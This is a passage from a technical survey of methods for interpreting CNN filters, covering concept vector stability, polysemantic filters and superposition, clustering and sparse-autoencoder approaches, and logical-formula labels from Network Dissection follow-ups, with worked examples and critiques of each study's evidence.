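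Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 training images per concept, since going up to 80 usually added little. However, they tested only heads, legs and torsos for the detectors, and stripes, zigzags and dots for the classifiers. Their runs also used the same source of images each time. A vector can be repeatable on one dataset and still depend heavily on it, as Ramaswamy and colleagues' comparison of two datasets showed.

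Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how the choice of random images used as negative examples changes the vector. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Their experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal data agree with this. The proof assumes a fixed set of concept examples, such as photographs of wheels, so adding random images won't help if those examples are unrepresentative.

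TCAV scores may keep varying even when the vector stabilizes, because they count only whether each effect is positive. Suppose the vector approaches a direction that has no effect on the class score for 20% of the images. Even tiny variations in the vector then determine whether those images count as positive. If they all switch together, the TCAV score changes by 0.2. Wenkmann and Garreau show that averaging over several independent runs divides the variance by the number of runs.

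## Polysemantic filters

A linear probe combines many filters to detect one concept. A single filter can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts. It is hard to decide which concepts count as unrelated, because the images that activate a filter most strongly can show very different things even when the filter responds to only one property they share.

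Filter 66 in AlexNet's conv5 is active on sheep, horses and cows. Fong and Vedaldi describe it as a filter for the torsos of farm animals, since its active regions fall on the torso in all three cases. "Farm animal torso" is a single concept, broader than "sheep" or "cow", so the filter isn't polysemantic.

A filter can also respond to a visual feature that different things share. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) describes a ResNet-50 filter, number 271, whose top images include both dogs and toy windmills. It seems to respond to the triangular shapes found in both dogs' ears and toy windmills. A strong response to plain triangles would support this explanation. The filter that responded to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws may be a similar case, because all three touch the ground.

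A wrong label can also make a filter look polysemantic. INVERT labelled one filter "African chameleon", although it responded to Chinese text. Someone who trusted that label and then noticed the response to text might conclude that the filter detects both. A researcher has to test each supposed concept separately to rule this out, for example with text-free photographs of chameleons.

### How one label hides a second concept

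Network Dissection keeps only the concept with the highest IoU, so its labels can't show that a filter is polysemantic. Suppose a filter is active on 40,000 pixels, half of them on cat faces and half on car fronts. Cat faces cover 50,000 pixels in the probing dataset, and car fronts cover 60,000. The filter's IoU is 20,000/70,000, or 0.29, for cat faces and 20,000/80,000, or 0.25, for car fronts. Both scores are far above the cutoff of 0.04, but the filter's only label is "cat face".

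The score doesn't reveal the problem either. If another filter is active on the same 20,000 cat pixels and on 20,000 pixels scattered over hundreds of other things, it gets the same label and the same IoU. Listing every concept above the cutoff would include the car fronts, but it would also give several names to filters that detect one thing, because a cat's face counts as both "cat" and "head". A label with OR, such as "cat face OR car front", can name both concepts.

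### Filters that are the best match for many concepts

Fong and Vedaldi looked for shared filters by finding the best single filter in a layer for each concept, then counting how many concepts each filter was best for. In AlexNet's conv1, about 15% of the filters were best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and about 15% were best for at least 30 concepts in classification.

These counts are weak evidence of polysemanticity. Every concept has a best filter, even if no filter matches it well, and conv1 has only 64 filters. The average conv1 filter is therefore the best one for 10.7 concepts in segmentation and 18.6 in classification. The filters that are best for at least 20 or 30 concepts may have less than twice the average. Conv5 has four times as many filters, so its averages are only 2.7 and 4.6.

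The concepts for which a filter is the best available match may also be related. A first-layer filter for green could be the best match for grass, trees, plants and bushes without being polysemantic. A more informative count would include only concepts that the filter matches well and that have no obvious feature in common.

*Zoom In* (2020) describes the best-known example of a polysemantic filter, a filter in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Images generated to maximise the filter's response contained cats' eyes and whiskers as well as shiny car parts. Olah and colleagues therefore concluded that the filter wasn't responding to a shared feature, such as the slight resemblance between a face and a car's headlights and grille. This is good evidence about one filter, but it doesn't show how common such filters are.

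### Superposition

One possible cause of polysemantic filters is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has filters by letting the features overlap. Cirillo and colleagues compare such a network to a compressed version of a much larger network whose neurons each respond to a single feature.

Suppose a layer has only two filters, A and B, and the network needs to detect wheels, dogs and text. The next layer can recover all three features by applying ReLU to weighted sums of A and B.

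| At this location | Filter A | Filter B | Wheel detector: A − B | Dog detector: B − A | Text detector: A + B − 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Text | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wheel and dog | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Filter A responds equally to wheels and text, and filter B responds equally to dogs and text, so both are polysemantic. The next layer can detect each feature correctly when it appears alone. But if a wheel and a dog appear at the same location, both filters respond as they would to text, so the next layer misses the wheel and the dog and detects text that isn't there. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

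In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn arrangements like this when trained on artificial data with rare features. They knew what the features were because they had created them. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real CNN, so researchers can't count them and compare the total with the number of filters.

A polysemantic filter also doesn't prove that its layer has too few filters. Suppose a layer has to represent only wheels and dogs, and has two filters, A and B. Wheels activate A at 8 and B at 6, while dogs activate A at 6 and B at 8. Both filters respond strongly to both concepts because the features don't line up with individual filters.

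### Clustering a filter's top images

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, split a filter by looking for groups among its top images. Their method needs no labels and has four steps:

1. Average each activation map in the layer, which gives every image one number per filter, and take the 100 images with the highest number for the chosen filter.
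2. Measure the distance between these images' lists of numbers, and keep merging nearby images into clusters until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold. This sets the number of clusters.
3. Sort the images again with k-means, which looks for that number of centres and assigns each image to the nearest one. Remove outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images.
4. Average the lists in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length 1. The result is a concept vector for that cluster.

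They applied this to a layer with 2,048 filters near the end of InceptionV3, a later version of GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. The top 100 images for filter 35 formed clusters of apples and sports scenes, plus a net-like pattern that they dropped because it had too few images. After this step, 52 images were left. Filter 16, which responds to many kinds of elliptical shape, had a single cluster.

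The number of clusters depends on the threshold. Filter 1 responds to underwater scenes. At one threshold, its images split into two clusters, scuba divers and general scenes such as coral, but at a higher threshold they formed one. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the filters they analysed, but this result also depends on the threshold.

Eight people then tested the concept vectors. They saw images that strongly matched one vector, plus an intruder from another vector for the same filter, and found the intruder every time. They also agreed with the suggested labels in 97% of their answers. People can therefore easily tell the clusters apart, but this doesn't show that the filter detects two separate concepts. The images for filter 271 would probably split neatly into dogs and windmills, and people would easily spot a windmill among dogs.

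The clustering could produce such splits by itself, because it compares images by the values of all 2,048 filters. Apples and footballs would form separate clusters even if the chosen filter responded only to roundness. One control is to run the same steps on 100 random images, or on the top images of a filter that clearly detects one thing. If these split as often, a split is weak evidence that the chosen filter is polysemantic. A researcher should also repeat the method on new photographs to see whether it produces the same vectors.

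### Comparing the clusters with chance

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to build a comparison with chance into the score itself. For each filter, they take the 50 image patches with the strongest responses, convert them to vectors with CLIP and sort them into two to five clusters with k-means. They then compute three scores:

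- $S$ measures how well separated the clusters are.
- $Q$ measures how closely the clusters match the images' class labels.
- $D$ measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. It is the gap between the best and second-best matching text prompts, averaged over the clusters.

They compare each score with 20 randomised versions, which have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and multiply the results:

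$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sigma\Big(\frac{S-\mu_S}{s_S}\Big)\,\sigma\Big(\frac{Q-\mu_Q}{s_Q}\Big)\,\sigma\Big(\frac{D-\mu_D}{s_D}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which Net2Vec uses to map sums to numbers between 0 and 1. A score at chance level gives 0.5, so a filter with all three scores at chance has an index of 0.125.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, filters in the last group of layers had a higher index than those in the group before. If we picked one real filter from the last group and one randomised version at random, the real filter would have the higher index 98.7% of the time.

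However, the comparison for $S$ can't work as Gupta and Kumar describe it. They randomise the patches by rotating all the patch vectors together, which leaves every distance the same. The clusters and their separation should therefore stay the same, apart from any randomness in k-means, and the calibrated $S$ should be close to 0.5 for every filter. Yet they report that it separates real filters from randomised ones perfectly. Their code may differ from the description, but the result isn't reliable evidence until someone explains the mismatch.

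A high index wouldn't rule out a broader concept. A filter for animal torsos could have separate clusters for sheep, cows and horses, each with its own class label and an obvious name. The ranking of filters is also unstable. Using 40 patches per filter instead of 50 produced a ranking with a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original.

To test whether the clusters affect a filter's response, the researchers took ten filters with a high index and, for each one, replaced the patch of an image that activated it most. A patch from the same cluster raised the response by an average of 0.15, relative to the filter's typical range. A patch from the filter's other cluster or from an unrelated filter lowered it.

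The drop for the other cluster is puzzling, because a polysemantic filter should respond strongly to both. The new patch may have clashed with its surroundings, or the second cluster may have contained weaker examples. A better test would place patches from both clusters on the same neutral background. If both kinds raised the response while patches of other things did not, that would support the claim that the filter detects both.

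### Grouping images by the filters below

PURE, the method that Dreyer and colleagues introduced, groups images by what causes the filter's response. If a filter detects both cats and cars, different filters in the layer below should drive it in each case. For each of the filter's 100 top images, the method calculates how much every filter $i$ in the layer below contributes to the response of filter $k$:

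$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

This is the activation of filter $i$ multiplied by the rate at which filter $k$'s activation changes with it. When filter $k$ is active and takes filter $i$'s output directly as input, that rate is the weight between the two filters.

Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 on a fur filter, 1 on a headlight filter and 0.5 on an edge filter. For an image of a cat, these three have activations of 8, 0 and 4, so their contributions are 8, 0 and 2. For an image of a car, the activations are 0, 8 and 4, so the contributions are 0, 8 and 2. The total is 10 for both images, but the contributions differ. K-means groups images by their contributions, usually into two groups, and the centre of each group becomes a "virtual neuron". The method assigns each new image to the nearest centre and leaves the network unchanged.

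Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the last layer before the output in three ResNets trained on ImageNet. PURE split one filter into printed letters and orcas, and another into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. To score the groups, they cropped each image to the part that mattered for the filter and compared the crops using CLIP. PURE's groups were more distinct than those made by clustering activations, the method O'Mahony and colleagues use. Activations also reflect parts of the image that are irrelevant to the filter. For a filter that detects vegetation on the horizon, two images had very different activations if one contained a boat and the other an aeroplane.

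CLIP's comparisons suggest that a few hundred of the 2,048 filters in the ResNet-50 layer are clearly polysemantic, whereas most of the analysed filters in InceptionV3 seemed polysemantic. These results come from different networks and different criteria, so neither gives a general rate for CNNs.

K-means always returns as many groups as the user requests, so getting two groups is not evidence of two concepts. Agreement with CLIP, which separates dogs from windmills for filter 271, is not evidence either. The contributions are more informative, but they could also differ between images of a single concept. For example, a car filter might rely on headlights in front views and on wheels in side views.

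An intervention would test the split more directly. For the filter that detects letters and orcas, a researcher could ablate the lower filters that contribute mainly to the orca group. If the groups are real, the response to orcas should fall sharply and the response to letters should barely change. The PURE experiments don't include this test.

### Splitting a filter without changing the network

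Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn the groups into actual parts of the network. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect the locations in the probing images where the filter responds most strongly.
2. At each location, multiply every incoming weight by the activation it applies to, and scale the resulting list of contributions to length 1.
3. Group the lists with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that chooses the number of clusters itself and leaves unclear cases out.
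4. Create one part of the filter for each cluster and divide the original weights among the parts. If a lower filter contributes much more to some clusters than to the others, only their parts get its weight. Otherwise, all parts get an equal share.
5. Add the parts' outputs together to recover the filter's original value.

In the earlier example, the cat part gets a weight of 1 on fur, 0 on headlights and half of the original edge weight, or 0.25. The car part gets 0 on fur, 1 on headlights and 0.25 on edges. For the cat image, the cat part's output is 8 + 1 = 9 and the car part's is 1, which add up to the original 10. The parts' weights always add up to the original weights, so the network's predictions don't change. A 2025 method by Hesse and colleagues also splits CNN filters exactly, but it needs class labels.

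A random division of the weights would also give an exact sum, so an exact sum doesn't show that the parts are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues tested random division as a control on DINOv2, a vision transformer. They scored the similarity of each part's top 100 images on a scale from 0 to 100. The original units and the random parts both scored 36, while DUNE's parts scored 65. The improvement therefore comes from how DUNE divides the weights, not simply from having more parts.

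This is the most convincing control in any of these papers, but it comes from a transformer. The method also handles only fully connected layers and 1-by-1 convolutions, so it can't yet split the 3-by-3 filters of VGG-16.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features in a whole layer instead of splitting filters one by one. It is a small extra network that converts the layer's activations $x$ into a longer list of features $h$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

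$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

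For the two filters in the superposition example, the autoencoder's three features could be the wheel, dog and text detectors. Filter values of 10 and 0 would activate only the wheel feature, and values of 10 and 10 would activate only the text feature. A wheel and a dog at the same location would also activate only the text feature, because the autoencoder receives only the layer's activations, which are the same in both cases.

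Bağcı and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on ConvNeXtV2-Base, a modern CNN, and compared them with DUNE. Similarity is the score for top images described earlier. Predictability is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between a unit's activations on new images and the activations predicted from a single concept. For the ranking, three AI models compared units in pairs and picked the one with the more coherent top images.

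| Units | Accuracy of the network | Similarity | Predictability | AI judges' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.74% | 9.9 | 18.2 | 6th |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 86.70% | 25.7 | 29.8 | 1st |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 86.69% | 30.4 | 33.0 | 2nd |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 86.67% | 23.4 | 27.5 | 3rd |
| DUNE | 86.74% | 32.7 | 18.5 | 4th |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 86.66% | 17.4 | 19.1 | 5th |

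DUNE's parts had the most similar top images, but a single concept predicted their activations hardly better than those of the original units. A label for one of these parts would therefore describe its strongest responses much better than its weaker ones. Single concepts predicted activations far better for three of the autoencoders. These autoencoders lowered the network's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, although they failed to reproduce about 15% of the variation in the layer's activations. They look more useful than DUNE for naming what this CNN detects.

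An autoencoder's features can still be products of its training, because the penalty favours sparse features regardless of the data. One check is to retrain the autoencoder from different random starting weights. A feature that disappears is less likely to be something the network itself represents. On DINOv2, the average similarity between matching features from different runs was 13% for the basic type of autoencoder and 87% for the Archetypal type, which is designed to be stable. As with probes, a further control would be to repeat the analysis on an untrained network.

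Cirillo and colleagues point out that even stable features may not include the concept a researcher wants to study. The best evidence that a feature is real comes from changing it and measuring a specific effect. Bağcı and colleagues did this in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, by changing the units most responsible for an object such as a cake. They counted how often the object disappeared from the caption and how many of the other objects remained.

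At the setting that best combined removal and retention, DUNE removed the target object from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects. The best autoencoder scored 53% and 60%, and the original units scored 55% and 41%. Splitting the units therefore made it easier to remove one concept without disturbing the rest. However, the test did not include randomly split units, and no one has yet reported the same experiment for the filters of a CNN classifier.

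## Labels built from logical formulas and from lower activation ranges

A filter that responds to both cat faces and car fronts needs a label that includes an OR. Mu and Andreas (2020) search for such labels automatically in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They keep Network Dissection's activation threshold and IoU score but replace the single concept with a formula that joins several concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. "A OR B" covers the pixels in either mask, "A AND B" covers the pixels in both, and "A AND NOT B" covers the pixels in the first mask but not the second.

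Suppose a filter is active on the first six pixels in a row of ten.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter active | x | x | x | x | x | x | | | | | |
| water | x | x | x | | | | x | x | | | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| river | | | | x | x | | | | x | | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| blue | | | | | | | x | x | | x | 0/9 = 0 |
| water OR river | x | x | x | x | x | | x | x | x | | 5/9 = 0.56 |
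| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | x | x | x | x | x | | | | x | | 5/7 = 0.71 |

"Water OR river" matches the filter better than either word alone because each word covers active pixels that the other misses. Excluding blue removes two pixels where the filter is inactive. Mu and Andreas report the resulting formula, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", for a real filter, number 483 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365.

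They took their concepts from the ADE20K part of Broden, which has 1,105 of them. That allows about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, too many to score one by one, so they used beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using each operator in turn, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and extend them again, up to a maximum length.

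### What the formulas found

The average IoU of the layer's 512 filters was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, a rise of 68%. Going beyond ten added little. In one of the clearest cases, filter 106, the single label "bullring" has an IoU of 0.05, while a formula of three concepts scores 0.12 and one of ten scores 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes eight kinds of sports ground, such as tennis courts and baseball fields, so "bullring" was far too narrow a label. The formula also excludes football fields and railings. Excluding railings may mean little, because a scene's mask covers the whole photograph and removing any part where the filter is inactive raises the score.

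Mu and Andreas then read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen filters. They judged 88 of them (69%) to be meaningful and 40 (31%) to be polysemantic:

- For 50 filters, the words were related, as in a list of bathroom fittings.
- For 28, the words were unrelated but the things looked alike. One filter labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seemed to respond to vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label.
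- For 10, the formula narrowed a concept, as in water that isn't blue.
- For the other 40, at least some of the concepts had nothing obvious in common.

Membership in the second group depends heavily on what the reader notices. Someone who missed the rails would call that filter polysemantic, and if all 28 filters in the group were reclassified this way, the polysemantic share would rise from 31% to 53%. As with the dogs and toy windmills of filter 271, testing the filter on pictures of plain vertical rails would be better than reading the formula more closely.

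Formulas also made the labels more distinct. With single concepts, 42% of the labels in use belonged to just one filter, compared with 97% at three concepts and 100% at ten. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that filters are more specialized than Network Dissection suggests. But with billions of formulas to choose from, two filters that respond to the same thing will rarely get the same one. At three concepts, for example, some filters were labelled "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and others "sink OR toilet OR countertop", which is little evidence that they detect different things.

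### Whether longer formulas fit noise

A search that allows up to ten concepts also includes every shorter formula, so raising the limit cannot lower the best IoU. If the extra concepts improve the match only by chance, the rise to 0.099 is weak evidence that longer formulas describe the filters better.

How easily can that happen? Suppose a formula and the active region share $I$ pixels and have a union of $U$. Adding a concept with OR brings in $a$ more active pixels and $e$ inactive ones. The active pixels are already part of the union, so the score rises when

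$$\frac{I+a}{U+e} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{a}{e} > \frac{I}{U}$$

At an IoU of 0.05, the new concept must add more than one active pixel for every 20 inactive ones. The filter must therefore be active on more than about 4.8% of the added pixels, nearly ten times the 0.5% expected by chance. A common concept unrelated to the filter is very unlikely to reach that.

A rare scene could enter a formula by chance. For example, a scene might have only ten photographs, each giving a map of 49 cells. If three of the photographs each happen to contain a patch of eight active cells, the filter is active on 24 of the scene's 490 cells, which is just enough for the scene to be added. With hundreds of scenes to choose from, such coincidences will occur. But ADE20K has 22,210 photographs, and so about 5,400 active cells per filter, and 24 more in the overlap would raise the IoU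 by only about 0.0001. Chance can therefore put odd words into a formula, but it seems far too weak to explain an average rise of 0.04.

A researcher could test this directly by searching for the formula on half of the photographs and scoring it on the other half. Mu and Andreas use the same images for both. If the ten-concept formulas still scored close to 0.099 on the held-out photographs, the extra concepts would reflect something stable about the filters. As a control, the researcher could shuffle the activation maps among the photographs and run the same search, which would show how much IoU it can reach by chance.

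A penalty on length would keep a concept only if it adds enough to be worth reading. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, repeated the comparison on the same layer with a limit of three concepts, and the average IoU rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.08. The first two extra concepts therefore add roughly 0.015 each, and the next seven only about 0.003 each. A penalty of 0.01 per concept would stop most formulas at around three concepts, the limit that later papers usually set.

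Even then, most of the filter's strong responses lie outside the label. In the same comparison, single-concept labels covered 14% of active pixels on average, and formulas covered 15%.

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object to using IoU both to choose a formula and to judge it. They propose a second score, Detection Accuracy, which is the share of images containing the label in which the filter is active somewhere on the labelled region. Three-concept formulas had higher IoU than single concepts for nearly every filter in four networks, but the single concept had higher Detection Accuracy for 56% of filters in ResNet-18, 54% in ResNet-50, 56% in DenseNet-161 and 38% in AlexNet. As formulas grew to ten concepts, IoU rose and Detection Accuracy generally fell.

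A longer label's lower Detection Accuracy doesn't show that its extra concepts are noise. Suppose a filter is active on the cat in 60 of 100 cat photographs and on the car in 40 of 100 car photographs. The label "cat" has a Detection Accuracy of 0.6, while "cat OR car" has 100/200, or 0.5. The longer label scores lower even though the filter responds to both concepts, because the score for "cat" ignores the 40 car photographs in which the filter is active.

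Detection Accuracy is more helpful as a stopping rule. When Makinwa and colleagues stopped the search once Detection Accuracy no longer rose, 245 of ResNet-18's 512 filters kept a single concept and the rest got formulas of varying length. This at least avoids giving every filter ten concepts just because the limit is ten.

### A search that can't miss the best formula

Beam search may also miss the formula with the highest IoU. For filter 56 of the ResNet-18, it returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.0451, although "(table OR chair) AND dining room" scores 0.0508. To find the better formula, the search would have to keep "table OR chair" after the second step. "Table OR chair" covers tables and chairs in every kind of room, so its IoU was probably too low for the search to keep it.

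La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, describe a search that can't lose the best formula in this way. They begin by dividing pixels into those with exactly one label and those with several:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{I_{\text{one}} + I_{\text{several}}}{A + E_{\text{one}} + E_{\text{several}}}$$

Here $A$ is the number of active pixels, $I$ is the number of active pixels that the formula covers, and $E$ is the number of inactive pixels that it covers. The division helps because two concepts can't share a pixel that has only one label. For those pixels, the algorithm can compute the effect of any operator from the counts alone: OR adds the two concepts' counts, AND gives zero, and AND NOT leaves the first concept's count unchanged.

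When pixels have several labels, the algorithm can only set limits on how many of them a formula covers. Suppose 40 active pixels have several labels, and two concepts cover 30 and 20 of them. Joined by OR, the concepts cover between 30 pixels (if one lies inside the other) and 40, while joining them by AND gives between 10 and 20. From these limits the algorithm calculates the lowest and highest IoU a formula could have. To allow for concepts it might still add, it assumes that each one would cover, in every image, as many active pixels as any concept in the dataset does.

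The algorithm then discards formulas that can't achieve the highest IoU. If a filter has 100 active pixels and one formula is certain to reach an IoU of 0.10, the algorithm can drop any formula that could never cover more than nine active pixels, however it is extended, because its IoU can't exceed 9/100. The upper limit is never too low, so the algorithm never discards the best formula. On Broden, the search took about 96 minutes per filter, similar to ordinary beam search. Beam search guided by the same limits took about two minutes.

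La Rosa and Gilpin report that 10% to 40% of beam-search formulas are not optimal on Broden, where concepts often overlap. The optimal formulas improve IoU only slightly.

| Network | Formulas that differ from the optimal one | Average IoU of these, beam search | Average IoU of these, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

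In 17% of the ResNet-18 cases and 27% of the DenseNet-161 cases, the two searches found formulas with the same concepts and the same IoU, but connected the concepts differently. Excluding these cases, beam search found a formula with a lower IoU than the other search did for about 7% of filters in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 28% in DenseNet-161.

Tied formulas can still give a reader different impressions of a filter. One beam-search formula was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that the filter ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so there is no evidence for this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers the same pixels without that implication.

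A small gain in IoU can also bring a large change in meaning, as in these filters from the ResNet-18:

| Filter | Beam search | Optimal search |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette (0.0875) | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior (0.1001) |
| 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow (0.0435) | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool (0.0466) |
| 41 | butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat (0.0687) | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop (0.0691) |

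Filter 39 looks like a bed filter in one column and a polysemantic filter in the other, although the scores differ by only 0.003. Anyone sorting filters as Mu and Andreas did could put it in either group. "Optimal" means only that no other formula of up to three concepts, built up one concept at a time, has a higher IoU on these photographs. Where several formulas nearly tie, listing them all would be more accurate than giving only the highest-scoring one. La Rosa and Gilpin mention this option but note that it gives the reader more to interpret.

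### Below the top 0.5%

All of these formulas describe only a filter's strongest responses. La Rosa and colleagues (2023) extended the search to weaker responses. They used K-means to sort a filter's non-zero activations into five ranges by size, then found the best three-concept formula for each range. Using an earlier way of estimating IoU cut the search from about an hour per filter to under two minutes. La Rosa and Gilpin later used five such ranges to compare human masks with open-vocabulary ones.

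The labels depend strongly on the activation range. When La Rosa and colleagues widened the active region of 100 filters from the top 0.5% of activations to as much as the top 50%, more of the labels were colours and fewer were objects. Zhou and colleagues had found the same shift. It may only reflect that large concepts can reach a higher IoU at looser thresholds.

La Rosa and colleagues argue that size can't be the explanation, because colours and objects have similar average areas. But the ceiling depends on a concept's total area over the whole dataset. An average colour appears in about 120 times as many Broden photographs as an average object, so colours would have a far larger total even with similar areas per photograph. Their better argument is that ranges of the same size from the top and bottom of the activations gave different mixes of categories, which size alone would not produce.

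### Default labels for weak responses

The table gives averages for the five ranges in the last layer of the ResNet-18, from weakest to strongest. The last column comes from 128 filters that La Rosa and colleagues inspected by hand.

| Range | IoU | Active pixels covered by the label | Label-masking score | Labels that are "unspecialized" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 54% | 0.64 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 0.68 | 37% |
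| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 0.62 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0.53 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 22% | 0.58 | 0% |

The lowest activation range has by far the highest IoU, but its labels are the least informative. They are mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across many filters. La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks and got similar labels for every range. They concluded that the search returns these labels by default when activations are unrelated to the concepts. They call ranges with these labels unspecialized.

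Chance can explain the high IoU. If a random third of all pixels fall in the range and three colours together cover 55%, the overlap is about 18% of pixels and the union about 70%, which gives an IoU of 0.26. At the usual threshold, where 0.5% of pixels are active, the expected IoU for a random region is at most 0.005. An IoU of 0.27 for weak activations may therefore be meaningless, whereas 0.05 for the strongest activations is well above chance.

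The DenseNet-161 layer studied has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative. In that layer, unspecialized (default) labels were most common in the middle activation range (95%) and rare in the lowest and highest (5% each). Default labels therefore go with activations near zero, whichever range contains them.

A default label doesn't prove that a range carries no information. A concept that covers 1% of all pixels can reach an IoU of at most 0.033 with a range that covers 30%, so a list of colours easily scores higher. La Rosa and colleagues also masked the activations in each range and counted how often the network changed its prediction. Masking the weakest range changed 9.7% of predictions, compared with 11.6% to 13.8% for the other four and 12.9% for the top 0.5%. The weak activations therefore carry some information that affects the output, even though colour names don't describe it.

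### Progressive specialization

In layers with ReLU, La Rosa and colleagues also noticed that lower activation ranges tend to get general labels, such as "building" or "sky", while higher ranges get more specific ones, a pattern they call progressive specialization. Filter 455, for instance, seems to respond to streets in more and more specific settings as its activation rises. They give examples but don't count how many filters follow the pattern.

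The labels do seem to apply to fewer photographs as activations get stronger. On average, 56% of the images with activations in the middle range have some of those activations in areas the label describes, compared with 35% in the fourth range and 21% in the strongest. These figures measure how widely a label applies, so they don't show whether one filter's five labels run from general to specific.

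La Rosa and colleagues observe that weaker activations often fall on whatever surrounds the object that the strongest ones mark. Part of this pattern may also come from enlarging the activation map, because interpolation produces a ring of intermediate values around every peak. If a filter responds only to cars, the ring will often fall on road, and the lower ranges could get the label "road" although the filter doesn't respond to roads. Showing the network the same road with the car removed would reveal whether the filter responds to the road or the label comes from interpolation.

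The label-masking test does something close to this by hiding everything in the photograph except the labelled region and running the network again. The score is the cosine similarity between the filter's original and new activations at the locations where the original activation was in the range.

The results are hard to interpret without a baseline. Cosine similarity ignores the strength of a response, so a filter whose response halved everywhere would still score 1. If four cells had equal values and masking set two of them to zero, the score would still be 0.71. The weakest range, where nearly all labels are defaults, scored 0.64, higher than the strongest range's 0.58. A high score therefore can't show that a label is specific to the filter. A researcher could get a baseline by keeping a random region of the same size visible and checking whether the score drops.

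### Five labels for one filter

La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 filters to be polysemantic across all five ranges, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31% for the strongest responses. They warn that these judgements are subjective. The increase could also come from judging five labels per filter instead of one. If each label independently had a 31% chance of seeming incoherent, the chance that at least one of five would is $1 - 0.69^5$, or 84%. Real ranges are not independent, and labels from different ranges also have to be related to each other, but the calculation shows that the 85% figure alone adds little to the 31% result.

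With 10 or 15 activation ranges instead of five, fewer than about 30% of the labels were new, and the scores fell slightly. Even five ranges may be more than necessary for a ReLU filter, since the first range almost always gets a default label.

The extra labels are a useful warning for researchers who would otherwise rely on a single label. A filter labeled "street" based on its top 0.5% of activations may also respond, more weakly, to windmills or closets. Filter 368, for example, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges.

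It is less clear that five labels explain the filter better. An explanation should let someone predict the filter's response to a new photograph, and the five formulas don't fully allow this because one pixel can satisfy several of them. A patch of grey road might match "black OR blue OR grey" for the weakest range, "road" for the third and "street" for the fifth, and a reader couldn't tell from the labels which response to expect. A researcher could add a rule, such as choosing the range in which pixels of that kind most often fall, and test whether it predicts responses to held-out photographs better than the single label does. If it doesn't, the extra formulas make the description longer without improving the explanation.

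## Testing whether a label describes a filter's responses

A good label should let people predict how a filter will respond to new photographs. Bau and colleagues used an easier test for Network Dissection's labels. For each filter in an AlexNet trained on Places205, they showed paid raters the 15 images with the strongest responses, with the active regions highlighted, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether the label described most of those regions.

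The results cover only filters that people could interpret, meaning those for which raters had agreed with an earlier human description. A second group of raters judged the human descriptions of these filters.

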